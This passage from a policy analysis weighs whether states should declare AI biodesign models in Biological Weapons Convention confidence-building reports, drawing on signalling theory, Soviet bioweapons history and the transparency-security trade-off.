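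In the table's last row, Belmark can check the entry in some way, though checking has its own difficulties. A peaceful state still files an entry that passes 80 percent of the time, but a hostile state does so only 20 percent of the time. The ratio is now 4 to 1, and Belmark's belief that the state is hostile falls to about 6 percent. All of the improvement comes from the lower rate for hostile states.

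The result also depends on how suspicious the rival already is. If Belmark's analysts had begun at 60 percent, the unchecked entry would take them to 53 percent and the checked one to 27 percent. An unchecked entry could even make a very suspicious government more suspicious. If the analysts thought that weapons programs file 90 percent of the time, as cover, it would raise their belief from 20 to 22 percent.

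Repeated declarations reassure a rival less when each is based on the last. Five unchecked entries in five years would bring the belief below 6 percent if each were independent evidence. But delegations told the Johns Hopkins researchers that they usually update last year's report, and a hostile state can reuse a cover story in the same way.

A rival may correctly revise its belief after reading a declaration and still act as before. If Belmark will keep its precautions in place until its belief drops below 10 percent, an unchecked entry that leaves the belief above that level won't change what Belmark does, even though its analysts gave the entry the right weight.

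### Cheap talk and costly signals

Political scientists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it, so a liar can send it as easily as an honest government. A costly signal, as used here, is an action that requires a sacrifice a peaceful state would accept but a hostile one would not. For example, a state might cut its offensive forces, which would hurt it much more if it planned to attack than if it didn't.

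Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, used game theory to show that trustworthy states can use signals to reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He applied the idea to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

In the model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020), two states meet twice, and each time both simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. A peaceful state gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if it defects while the other cooperates. For a hostile state, these two payoffs are reversed. Either kind gets nothing if both defect, and loses a point if it cooperates while the other defects. Neither state knows which kind it is facing. A multiplier on all the first meeting's points can make its stakes smaller or larger than those of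 the second.

If little is at stake in the first meeting, a hostile state loses little by cooperating to win the other's trust, which it can exploit when more is at stake. If too much is at stake, even a peaceful state won't risk cooperating. In a range between these extremes, peaceful states cooperate and hostile ones defect, so a state's choice reveals whether it is hostile.

With these payoffs, if each state thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the other is peaceful, the stakes of the first meeting must be between 50 and 100 percent of the second's. If they think the chance is 10 percent, the stakes must be between 20 and 25 percent. Kydd concluded that a suitable range exists however little the two sides trust each other, and it does in this example. But the range is narrow when trust is very low, and real governments have no formula for finding it.

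An AI entry that nobody can check would do little to reassure a rival, because an official might write one in a few days whether the program is peaceful or hostile. A hostile state wouldn't have to lie much, since it could describe its peaceful institute accurately and leave out the other one. The Soviet Union took part in the CBM exchange in the late 1980s while running a very large offensive program. Interviewees in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* expected states to be similarly selective today, and unlikely to share anything incriminating or anything that others can't already find elsewhere.

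A more sensitive declaration can be harder for a peaceful state to make without being any more convincing. At level 5 of the specimen, Arvenia admits that its antibody model does poorly on coronaviruses, which a peaceful government would rather not tell its neighbors. But a hostile Arvenia could make up the same 58 percent score without giving anything up. The disclosure therefore hurts the honest state and not the liar, whereas a signal that separates the two must be harder for the liar to send.

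To reassure Belmark, Arvenia would have to do something that is hard to combine with running a weapons program. It could move the work out of the defense ministry's control, or host foreign scientists at the institute for long stays. The CBM report would be a convenient place to announce either step, but most of the reassurance would come from the step itself.

Yoder and Haynes also tested the model on people in a laboratory. As predicted, peaceful players identified one another most easily when the first meeting's stakes were in the middle range. But the effect was much smaller than the theory predicts. Even the best signals left players quite uncertain, and pairs of peaceful players often ended up competing. Low initial trust also made cooperation much harder, although in theory the right stakes should overcome it.

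Players in the laboratory game knew the payoffs and saw every move, which made the game easier than diplomacy in that respect. Belmark's analysts would have neither advantage. The calculation in the table assumes that the analysts update their beliefs perfectly, so it probably overstates how much a peaceful state would gain by filing a declaration, especially with a rival that already distrusts it.

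### When peaceful and hostile uses look alike

Belmark needs to know what Arvenia intends because the treaty's ban depends on purpose. Bijl and colleagues consider malicious intent almost impossible to prove and suggest judging laboratories by what outsiders can observe. Their framework sorts facilities into four risk tiers using indicators of technical risk, management oversight, negligence and transparency. Vague research aims, hidden protocols and poor safety planning would count against a facility.

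This would help Belmark if hostile programs were worse run and more secretive than peaceful ones, as some probably are. But a disciplined weapons program could have an excellent safety committee, and a poor university might have none. The framework seems better suited to finding negligence, which is also one of its aims, than to telling a careful hostile institute from a careful peaceful one.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe offer a more general explanation of why states can control some dual-use technologies by agreement but not others. Control depends partly on how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When the two look alike, states need close monitoring to detect cheating. Control also depends on integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology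 will see much that is unrelated to the agreement, such as trade secrets or other weapons. If a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, states need intrusive monitoring but can't accept what it would reveal. They call this the "dead zone" for arms control.

Rockets are one of the clearest cases among the 24 weapons technologies used to test the theory. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets still took off from well-known launch centers. The United States could now tell them apart from a distance, so it dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit missiles.

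Civilian and military nuclear plants are harder to tell apart, since the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But nuclear technology has few other uses, and an inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about the rest of a country's forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviets would use inspections for industrial espionage. They also recognized that inspections would make an attack less likely by showing Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb. Arvenia wants the same kind of reassurance, but in the German case it came from inspectors rather than from a government declaration.

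Vaynman and Volpe use four criteria to judge how easily a technology's military uses can be distinguished from its civilian ones: its physical features, how states develop it, how they deploy it, and how long it takes to convert from one use to the other. Biodesign models are hard to distinguish on all four. A model is a set of files on ordinary processors for either use. Developers train it in much the same way for both, and staff can run it from the same office. Converting it may require no construction, because the same people can give the same model a different task. Satellites detected the building work at Sergiev Posad-6, but they couldn't detect a model being given a new task.

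Because conversion is fast, even a completely true declaration can soon be out of date. If Belmark could confirm every line of the specimen entry in April, it would know only what the institute had been doing up to the previous December. A report on a high-containment laboratory goes out of date more slowly, because a laboratory that was peaceful in December would still have the same floor plan and equipment in April.

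Biodesign models are also deeply integrated into civilian life, with drug companies and universities using them every day. To confirm what the Arvenian institute did with its 200,000 processor-hours on the national supercomputer, a foreign inspector would need access to records on a machine that also runs other people's work, some of it commercial and perhaps some of it military.

On this theory, the facts a state can comfortably share tend not to distinguish peaceful programs from hostile ones. The budget and processor count in the specimen could be the same for either. The statement that the genome model's data excludes viruses that infect humans is more informative, because the exclusion limits what the model is good for. But Belmark couldn't confirm it without close access to the model, and even then Arvenia might have a second version elsewhere.

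The dead zone may not settle whether declaring biodesign capabilities can reassure a rival. Vaynman and Volpe studied weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and deliberately left out technologies that only help to produce or improve weapons, a category that includes biodesign models. They do expect attempts to control military AI to meet "insurmountable challenges", for much the same reasons. But they are writing about limits on weapons, and in a CBM report a state only describes what it has.

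Vaynman and Volpe's treatment of chemical weapons is also hard to reconcile with their treatment of biological ones. They rate both technologies (biology since 1953) as having narrow military use, wide civilian use, and military and civilian activities that are hard to tell apart. Yet they put biology in the dead zone and chemistry outside it because chemical weapons had only a niche military role, which is also true of biological weapons. The chemical weapons treaty provides for intrusive inspections, although the chemical industry pressed for limits on those inspections to protect its trade secrets. So wide civilian use and similar-looking activities make checking difficult but not impossible. Vaynman and Volpe rate biology as only moderate support for their theory.

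For technologies in the dead zone, they suggest that states focus on managing behavior instead of limiting capabilities. Other states can then respond only after the damage is done, which is a serious drawback when the damage might be an epidemic. A compromise for biology would be to ask states more about laboratory work and less about software, because making and testing a design takes materials and equipment that an outsider has some chance of noticing.

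### What a report can do without changing a rival's mind

Defenders of CBM reports can reply that this is the wrong test, because the reports have other uses. The best evidence on the reports is in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, which drew on interviews with 53 people from 24 countries. The interviewees generally thought that the reports contribute to their intended purpose, though with major obstacles. The paper itself reaches a harsher conclusion, that CBMs have made no meaningful difference to confidence in compliance. NTI reports a widespread view that the present measures are necessary but insufficient.

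These are all opinions, because the researchers asked people what reports achieve and did not track whether any reader's suspicions fell. The sample also leans toward people who care about the reports. Of the 23 interviews with delegations, 17 were with states that submit regularly, and about half of the invitations to delegations went unanswered.

Many delegations said that preparing their own report shows them which institutions do what and whom to call there, and exposes gaps in how they carry out the treaty. An AI entry could be especially useful in this way, because few governments are likely to have a full list of the biodesign models in their own country. This benefit doesn't depend on a rival trusting the report or even receiving it, so a government could do the survey and keep the results to itself.

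A report also gives other states something specific to ask about. Without an AI entry, Belmark's diplomats can only ask whether Arvenia has a weapons program, which is close to an accusation. Several years of entries would let them ask why the institute's computing tripled or what happened to the genome model. The Johns Hopkins interviewees thought software could help pick out changes from earlier reports.

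But no formal process exists for asking such questions. Article V obliges states parties to consult one another about problems, but only a few delegations had raised CBM reports directly with another state. Several interviewees wanted something more collegial and less official than Article V, so that a question wouldn't feel like an audit. Similarly, 77 percent of respondents to the ISU's poll saw value in some kind of collective discussion of reports, according to the United Nations transcript. The poll didn't test whether they would answer questions about their own reports, which is harder than favoring discussion in general.

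I think the best reply is that a declaration puts a government's account on record, where later evidence can contradict it. Suppose Belmark's analysts have read Arvenia's declaration and put the chance that Arvenia is hostile at 16 percent. They then find a conference paper about a model that the institute had last year but didn't declare. If hostile states leave out such a model 40 percent of the time and peaceful states do so by mistake 10 percent of the time, the analysts should raise their estimate to 43 percent. If Arvenia had declared nothing, the paper would have shown only that the institute works on AI.

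The prospect of such discoveries also makes the original entry more convincing, because exposure would hurt liars and hardly affect honest states. A hostile government that fears exposure will file less often, or will have to declare more of what it is doing. How much this helps depends on how likely a lie is to come out. That chance may be small for a model that a few people run on an ordinary server and never publish.

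Honest mistakes weaken the effect too. Interviewees described reports that were wrong because staff had little time or because countries understood a term such as "biodefense" differently. "Biodesign model" would be at least as hard to define. If peaceful states left out a model by mistake 30 percent of the time instead of 10, the conference paper would raise the Belmark analysts' estimate from 16 percent only to 20, its level before Arvenia filed anything. An AI form with a few precise questions would reduce honest errors and make a real contradiction easier to recognize.

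## Could a declaration advertise capability and prompt rivals to race?

A rival may fully believe a declaration and respond by expanding its own program. Suppose Belmark accepts that the Arvenian institute has 38 staff, 64 graphics processors and its own genome model. Belmark's officials could conclude that such models work, that their own country has fallen behind, or that Arvenia wants the models for weapons. Each conclusion would draw on different lines of the specimen entry and lead to a different response.

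| What Belmark concludes | Lines that do most to suggest it | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| The technology works | Test results (level 5) and, more weakly, the fact that a government pays for the program (level 1) | Try the same approach |
| Belmark is behind | Budget and staff (level 2), processors (level 3), unpublished data (level 4) | Spend more to catch up |
| Arvenia is hostile | Defense ministry money and military staff (level 2), the organisms in the data (level 4) | Build defenses, or weapons |

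### How a true entry can cause alarm

Belmark's scientists can read papers to learn that published models work, but they couldn't read the institute's unpublished test results. Those results suggest that about 30,000 measurements are enough to make an antibody model useful for influenza viruses. Without the declaration, Belmark would have had to pay to find that out. The poor score for coronaviruses might also save it from copying something that doesn't work.

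Even a budget figure can persuade scientists that a field is promising. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, quotes the Soviet bioscientist Aleksandr Baev on how he became interested in the new genetics. He was impressed partly by the news that the US Congress had set aside $10 million for geneticists in its 1971 budget. That year, Baev and three other scientists sent the Soviet leadership a memorandum on using molecular biology for weapons, according to slides that the biological weapons expert Milton Leitenberg prepared for a talk at CISSM (2013), a security studies center at the University of Maryland.

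A government that learns it is behind may try to catch up even in a technology it considers unimportant. Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet war planner whom Zilinskas cites, said that chemical weapons had lost their significance once nuclear weapons existed, but that the Soviet Union still matched every American chemical agent and means of delivery because it could not concede superiority to the United States. If Belmark's leaders think like this, they could budget to match the processor count in Arvenia's entry, whether or not they have a use for the machines, and a yearly report would give them a new figure to match every April.

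A large program can also look more threatening after an honest declaration, even if the rival trusts the declaring state a little more. Belmark's concern depends on how likely Arvenia is to be hostile and how much harm a hostile Arvenia could do. In the earlier example, an unchecked entry lowered the likelihood from 20 to 16 percent. Suppose it also reveals that the program is twice as large as Belmark's analysts thought, so they raise their estimate of the possible harm from 10 to 20 units. The expected harm then rises from 2 (20 percent of 10) to 3.2 (16 percent of 20). To cancel out the doubling, the entry would have to halve the likelihood to 10 percent, which only the checked entry in that example did.

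The same reasoning supports declaring when the rival has overestimated the program. Zilinskas reports that the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, often gave the General Staff vastly exaggerated figures on American forces, which helped secure money for new weapons. Soviet officials who lacked other information could hardly dispute the figures. A credible declaration would give skeptics in such a government evidence against inflated estimates. Arvenia may not know whether Belmark's current estimate is too high or too low, so it can't be sure whether its entry will calm or alarm Belmark.

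### When states reveal a military advantage

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, but an American bomber attacks before the Soviets announce it. A deterrent can't work if nobody knows about it. Green and Long's *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) begins with the film, and their later article *Conceal or Reveal?* (winter 2019–20) develops a theory of when states reveal such secrets.

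The theory concerns clandestine capabilities, meaning military capabilities that depend on secrecy to work. For example, a navy may be able to follow a rival's submarines without being noticed. If it tells the rival, the rival may become more cautious in a dispute, but it may also build quieter submarines. If the navy says nothing, it preserves its advantage for a war but gains no influence in peacetime because, as *Conceal or Reveal?* explains, the rival doesn't know the real balance of power.

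Most earlier scholars thought states had little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long argue that a long peacetime competition can give them one. They argue that a state is more likely to disclose a capability if it may be able to duplicate it, because it could then fall back on another source of advantage if it lost the first. Disclosure is also more likely if the state doubts that its rival can respond with countermeasures.

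In simplified form, a state benefits from revealing a capability if G > p × L, where G is the political gain, p is the chance that the rival adapts and L is what the state loses if the rival does. If a capability is worth 10 to the state and revealing it brings a political gain of 2, the state should reveal it only if the rival has less than a 20 percent chance of neutralizing it. L is lower if the state has a substitute for the capability, and p is lower if the rival is slow or poor.

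Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that a state may reveal something deliberately to provoke a rival that only partly understands what it has seen into spending money on countermeasures. That would be reckless in biology, because the rival might decide that it needed weapons of its own. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss the danger of technology spreading in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, an exchange of letters with Green and Long. Biodesign models are especially easy to imitate, so the audience for a disclosure includes third countries as well as the rival.

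### Which biodesign models are worth advertising?

Suppose Arvenia has a model that looks for signs of deliberate engineering in genetic sequences from an outbreak. If Belmark knew about it, a Belmark official who hoped to pass off an attack as a natural epidemic would be less confident of getting away with it. But if Belmark also knew what the model looks for and what it misses, its scientists could try to avoid detection. Arvenia could therefore get much of the benefit by disclosing only that the model exists, at level 1 or 2 of the specimen entry, and would take a much larger risk by describing how well it works, at level 5. That risk would be smaller if Arvenia had other, independent ways of detecting an attack.

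A vaccine-design model is easier to advertise, because it doesn't rely on surprise. If it works for many pathogens, a rival can't easily make it useless by switching pathogens. Belmark's planners would have to expect that Arvenia could soon protect its people, which makes an attack less attractive. This might not deter them much, though, since Arvenia would still have to test and manufacture the vaccine.

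Belmark could also see the vaccine model as a threat. A country that can protect its own troops and population has less to fear from using a contagious weapon, so a rapid vaccine program could look like preparation for an attack. Arvenia could reduce this suspicion by offering to share vaccines with its neighbors, since doing so would undermine any plan to infect them.

A model that predicts the traits of pathogens, such as whether a new variant of a virus would escape existing immunity, is the hardest of the three to advertise. It is plainly dual-use. It doesn't stop an attack by itself, so announcing it would do little to deter one, and Belmark's obvious response would be to build its own. By Green and Long's reasoning, Arvenia should probably keep the model secret.

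But their theory is about states that want to impress a rival with their strength. Arvenia wants to show that it has no interest in biological weapons, and a secret trait model would look very bad if Belmark discovered it later. Arvenia might do better to declare the model early, together with the vaccine work it supports and the papers its scientists have published.

The general case for advertising defenses is that states won't invest in a weapon they expect to fail, and the Soviet record offers some support for this. According to Zilinskas, some officials in the Soviet defense ministry in the late 1960s thought the biological program was ineffective and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. He suggests their view might have been strengthened when the United States gave up biological weapons, partly because it saw them as lacking military usefulness.

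The skeptics lost the argument, however, and the new Soviet program tried to get around vaccines, antibiotics and detection methods, according to the CISSM slides. Visible defenses may therefore discourage a government that is undecided about biological weapons, but a government already committed to them tries to defeat those defenses.

### The Soviet Union after the American renunciation

An opponent of AI declarations could argue that a rival can't race against a program it doesn't know about. The Soviet biological weapons program is a useful test of this claim because the Soviet government expanded it just as the United States was ending its own.

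President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program in November 1969. American and foreign journalists watched the destruction of the weapons, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons buildings that were becoming cancer research laboratories. He complained that the visit was superficial. By then, his own government had already decided to expand its program. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, an opinion piece by Leitenberg, dates the Central Committee's approval of a massive expansion to the end of 1971, a few months before the BWC opened for signature. Zilinskas puts the decision between 1969 and 1971.

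Many people in the Soviet biological weapons program were told that the United States had never stopped developing such weapons. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists for their history of the program. The scientists said they had to attend briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, made this claim and said the Soviet Union had to develop the weapons too. Some considered this a crude appeal to patriotism. According to the CISSM slides, the briefers never presented any evidence.

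Soviet leaders also made this claim. In May 1990, after a defector had exposed the program, Lev Zaikov, the party secretary responsible for the defense industry, described it in a memorandum to Mikhail Gorbachev and said that the United States was doing the same. When American and British officials confronted Gorbachev, he denied that the Soviet Union had biological weapons and said he had heard that their countries did.

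These statements are weak evidence of what Soviet leaders believed, because claiming that the Americans were doing it too was also a convenient excuse. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the KGB and the GRU must have had intelligence showing that the American program was over, but did not necessarily pass it on. The claim was hard to correct because very few officers were cleared to know about the Soviet biological program.

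Soviet readers also found hostile intent in published US documents. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals wrote in an American magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that the United States had long worked on "genetic weapons". They cited US defense appropriations documents from 1963 and 1970. In 1970 a US Army journal had published a doctor's article about weapons that might affect only some ethnic groups. Soviet officers may have assumed that the US government approved of the idea, because the Soviet press rarely printed such articles without official approval.

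Zilinskas has no doubt that both articles reached Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the Soviet program, but he cites no record of this. The generals' article appeared years after the decision to expand the program, so it can illustrate how Soviet officers thought but can't explain that decision. Zilinskas also thinks Smirnov probably told his colleagues that the Americans had moved their weapons work to universities and private companies, which today's CBM forms largely omit. If an AI entry covered these institutions, a government that already suspected them of weapons work could take the entry as reassurance or as a list of places where that work might be happening.

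The expansion had other causes that no American declaration would have removed. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who did most to promote it, wanted money for Soviet molecular biology, which had fallen far behind the West. He supposedly said the party's Central Committee would never fund ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas warns that the quotation may be apocryphal, but former weapons scientists largely agreed that Ovchinnikov was the most influential in winning support. In his slides, Leitenberg raises the more cynical possibility that Soviet leaders saw the American withdrawal as a chance to gain an advantage.

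### Did American disinformation make it worse?

The United States itself had encouraged the belief that it was still making biological weapons. According to the CISSM slides, it fed false information to Soviet intelligence from about 1965 to mid-1971 through Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer secretly working for the Americans, and through other channels. At first it aimed to mislead the Soviets about which biological agents it had chosen. After Nixon's announcement, it pretended that it still had a covert offensive program.

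Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, argued that this deception may have encouraged the Soviet biological weapons program, because the Soviet leadership intensified the work in January 1973, around the time it received the false reports. Leitenberg and Zilinskas also criticized the operation, calling it "a horrendous mistake" in a quotation included in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of their book. In Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they suggested that it may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax.

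Leitenberg's own slides also give reasons for doubt. The false information isn't mentioned in any of the available Politburo documents or in any account of the scientists' 1971 memorandum or the decision that followed, and none of the people he and Zilinskas interviewed had heard of it.

The dates are another problem for Garthoff's argument. If the Central Committee approved the expansion at the end of 1971, the January 1973 step may only have carried out that decision. The deception began early enough to have influenced the 1971 decision, but nobody has found evidence that it did. The FAS summary's more modest suggestion, that the deception may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held, fits the evidence better. The Russian archives that might settle the question remain closed.

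The Soviet case doesn't support the idea that secrecy reliably prevents races. The Soviet Union expanded its program against a rival program that no longer existed, and American deception can only have made that mistake harder to correct. But the case doesn't prove that openness works either, because destroying the weapons in front of journalists and giving Petrovsky a tour didn't visibly change Soviet policy.

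Ignorance of the Soviet program doesn't fully explain why the United States didn't resume making biological weapons. Defenders of secrecy could point out that US intelligence on the program was meager in the 1970s. But after the defector revealed it in 1989, the United States and Britain protested in private and pressed for inspections, and neither started a weapons program of its own.

### Commercial races and weapons races

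Governments openly cite their rivals' progress to justify spending on AI and biotechnology. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an advisory body created by the US Congress, warned that China was moving ahead and recommended at least $15 billion in federal spending over five years.

Neither document calls for biological weapons, and much of what they propose would help American companies, laboratories and workers compete. A country that loses a commercial race may lose sales, jobs and control over its supply of medicines, but it can buy the better product from the winner. If a country thinks it is losing a weapons race, however, it fears an attack and has a reason to act quickly and in secret.

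An AI entry in a CBM report would probably add little to the commercial race. Companies and universities already advertise their best results to attract investors and staff, and governments follow those results closely. Declaring work at defense institutes could have more effect, because these institutes advertise less and foreign readers are quicker to associate their work with weapons.

The two kinds of race can still be hard to tell apart. The American commission presented biotechnology as a matter of both national security and prosperity, and a foreign official could take a subsidy for drug companies as cover for military work, much as Smirnov probably did with American universities. NTI warns that accusations and misunderstandings over biological research could lead to an arms race, but gives no example of a government that has started a weapons program for this reason.

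Public statements are a poor way to detect an arms race, because a government that admitted to developing biological weapons in response to a rival would be admitting a breach of the BWC. A government's spending and secrecy are better clues. If Belmark responded to Arvenia's entry with research grants and more processors, it could be competing for markets or improving its defenses. Arvenia would have more reason to worry if Belmark moved its biologists into closed military laboratories and stopped publishing their work.

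Vladimir Putin came unusually close to a public statement in early 2012, when he listed "genetic" weapons among the new types the Russian defense ministry should develop. He may not have meant a biological weapon, and he didn't mention a rival's program. Zilinskas still treats the remark and Russia's refusal to open its military biological institutes to outsiders as reasons to think Russia might start a new offensive program. Zilinskas had better grounds for suspicion than the Soviet generals who studied American budgets, because Russia had inherited those institutes from a real weapons program.

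## Would a declaration expose gaps in biodefense?

Suppose Belmark does have a biological weapons program. Its planners would read Arvenia's CBM report to find an agent that Arvenia can't detect or treat. No government would report such a gap directly, but every defensive program has limited money and staff, so a list of what it works on is also a rough guide to what it neglects.

A general statement of purpose, such as the specimen's "antibodies and vaccines against natural outbreaks and biological attack", gives the planners almost no useful information. The entry becomes useful to them at level 4, where Arvenia names the organisms behind its models.

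Test results are more sensitive than the existence of a program. If Belmark knows that Arvenia has a detection model but not how well it works, its planners have to consider that it might work well. That doubt protects Arvenia even if the model is poor, and a published score removes it. At level 5, the planners learn that the antibody model does little better than guessing on coronaviruses, and they could act on this long before Arvenia had collected better data and produced a treatment.

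Governments look for weaknesses in their own biodefenses. Tucker's *Biological Threat Assessment*, citing an unclassified summary of the order, reports that in April 2004 President George W. Bush ordered an assessment every four years of how effective American biodefense was and where it was vulnerable. A government can announce such an assessment at little risk, but the findings would be very useful to an attacker.

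### Three harmless entries

A reader may be able to infer unpublished findings through aggregation, which means combining separately harmless facts into a sensitive conclusion. Suppose Arvenia's health ministry has published a list of four priority threats, called Agents 1 to 4 here. Three teams at the institute then each write an entry for the CBM report.

| Entry | What the team writes | What a reader of this entry alone can't tell |
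|---|---|---|
| Datasets | The institute holds laboratory data on Agents 1, 2 and 3. | Whether the data led to any defense |
| Detection models | The institute has a detection model for every agent in its datasets, and for no others. | Which agents these are |
| Treatment models | The institute has a model for designing treatments for every agent it can detect. | Which agents these are |

The dataset entry lists the agents and the other two entries describe the defenses, so a reader needs all three to learn that Arvenia has detection and treatment models for Agents 1 to 3. Agent 4 is on the ministry's list, but none of the entries covers it.

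An official who reviewed the entries one at a time would probably approve all three. To notice the problem, the official would have to read them together, alongside other documents a foreign reader might have, including other ministries' publications and Arvenia's earlier reports. Few national contact points have time for this, and many would not know about the other documents.

### What the inference assumes

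The planners' most important assumption is that the list is complete. Suppose they start with a 30 percent chance that Arvenia has no models for Agent 4. In 100 such cases, Arvenia would have no models in 30, and the report would omit Agent 4 in all of them. In the other 70, the report would omit Agent 4 only if Arvenia had left the work out. If Arvenia does that 10 percent of the time, Agent 4 would be missing in seven more cases. So if Agent 4 is missing from the report, the chance that Arvenia has no models for it is 30 in 37, or 81 percent.

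| How often Arvenia leaves out such work | Updated belief that it has no models for Agent 4 |
|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| 10 percent of the time | 81% |
| 50 percent of the time | 46% |
| Always | 30% |

Arvenia can therefore prevent this inference by keeping some of its work classified, or by omitting a few unimportant projects so that an agent's absence from the list reveals little. This works only if Belmark knows the list is incomplete. If Belmark's planners wrongly believe it is complete, they may expect no defense against Agent 4 and attack with it, undeterred by the models Arvenia kept secret.

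The planners also assume that the list of models shows which agents Arvenia can defend against. Arvenia may have no model for Agent 4 because an old vaccine already works well against it, or because it relies on an ally's laboratory. Arvenia may also be less protected against Agents 1 to 3 than the list suggests, because a treatment model protects no one until somebody has made and tested a treatment. A careful planner would treat Agent 4's absence from the list as a lead for Belmark's spies to follow up.

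When a state omits work from its declaration, it confuses rivals looking for reassurance as well as attackers. If Belmark's diplomats know that Arvenia leaves out half of its sensitive work, they can't tell whether the missing half is defensive.

### What readers can already find

A patient reader can already look for gaps by checking which well-known threats are missing from the organisms listed in a country's biodefense facility sheets. An AI entry at level 4 would add a second list, of the organisms in the models' data. If Agent 4 appeared on the first list but not the second, Arvenia would look less exposed than the three entries suggested. If it appeared on neither, the case for a gap would be stronger.

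Form A has no question about AI, so a country's biodefense program may use AI even if its declaration doesn't mention it. The American program does use AI, as the antibody work at Livermore shows. A reader can therefore learn little about gaps in a country's AI work from an omission in today's forms, but an omission would be informative if states adopted an AI form.

Governments can also describe their defenses without naming agents. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report*, which covers the two years to June 2025, refers to building resilience to "a spectrum of biological threats". Nobody could work out from that phrase which threats the country handles badly. A facility sheet in Part 2 is much more specific.

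The lists in CBM reports are not always complete. Pandora Report (2024), a biosecurity newsletter, notes that Russia has not declared on its Form A a laboratory of the highest containment level at Sergiev Posad-6, the site where satellites photographed new buildings. A 2017 scientific article with a co-author from the defense ministry institute there had confirmed that the laboratory existed.

### Enough to convince a rival without helping it

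Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons because of a trade-off between transparency and security. An agreement has to let the monitoring state see enough to be confident that the other is complying, but not so much that it gains a large military advantage.

In their model, one state could build new weapons, and the other offers it concessions for not doing so. If the monitoring state catches the other cheating, it withdraws the concessions. In simplified form, and ignoring the discount on future payoffs, the state that could arm will comply if

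[λ + (1 − λ) × τ] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward a cheating state would lose, G is what it would gain from the new weapons, and k is the cost of trying.

Suppose λ is 10 percent, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. The right side is then 4 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so monitoring has to detect at least a third of attempts. If G, the value of the weapons, were 80 instead, monitoring would have to detect at least two thirds.

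Security limits how open a state can be. As a state opens up, its cheating becomes easier to detect, but the monitoring state also learns things that would help it in a conflict. Beyond some point, the monitoring state would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement. Suppose that point comes when the monitoring state can detect half of all attempts to cheat. If the weapons are worth 50, any level of openness with a detection rate between 33 and 50 percent will work, but if they are worth 80, no level will, because convincing the monitoring state would take more openness than the monitored state can safely allow.

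In Coe and Vaynman's model, the obstacle to an agreement is that monitoring exposes other secrets, which they describe as "colocated" with the weapons. The temptation to cheat is not enough to prevent an agreement, because if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could increase it until cheating was no longer worthwhile. They expect the trade-off between checking compliance and exposing secrets to be mild for a country with a free press and civilian-owned sites, and severe for a closed country whose army runs the sites.

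Biodefense is especially awkward to declare because the same facts that show compliance also reveal weaknesses. A state that shows which agents its defensive program covers also gives some idea of which ones it doesn't. Missile inspections are sometimes easier to limit, since inspectors can count the missiles without entering the building next door.

Coe and Vaynman support their theory with historical cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even once it had suspended its banned weapons programs, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The resulting suspicion contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain had a worry close to Arvenia's and resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit the construction of large warships,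 which they could count through espionage.

This evidence comes largely from what policymakers said about their fears, and a government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can cite security. The theory is about limits on weapons, but Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reporting as a form of openness and warn that it "may enable unintended inferences about undisclosed information". The inference about Agent 4 is an example.

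In the specimen entry, levels 1 to 3 are fairly safe for Arvenia but do little to convince Belmark. The trade-off is sharpest at level 4, because the organisms in the training data are some evidence of what the models are for but also give the planners the information they need to look for gaps.

Level 5 is a poor choice. It reveals the most about Arvenia's weaknesses and adds little reassurance, since a hostile state could invent its scores. Perhaps none of the five levels would convince a reader as suspicious as Belmark, who can't check any of the declared information.

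### The American rejection of the draft protocol

The United States made a similar argument in Geneva on 25 July 2001, when it rejected the draft protocol to the BWC that negotiators had worked on for six and a half years. The draft would have required states to declare certain biological facilities and admit international visitors to some of them. Ambassador Donald Mahley told the negotiators that no change to the text would make it acceptable (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

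The draft required states to declare only part of their biodefense work. Mahley said this gave too little protection to the facilities it covered and let a weapons program hide in those it didn't. But declaring all biodefense work, he said, would make the risk to sensitive information "truly unbearable". He added that the United States had the most to lose because its biodefense program was the most extensive that any participant had described.

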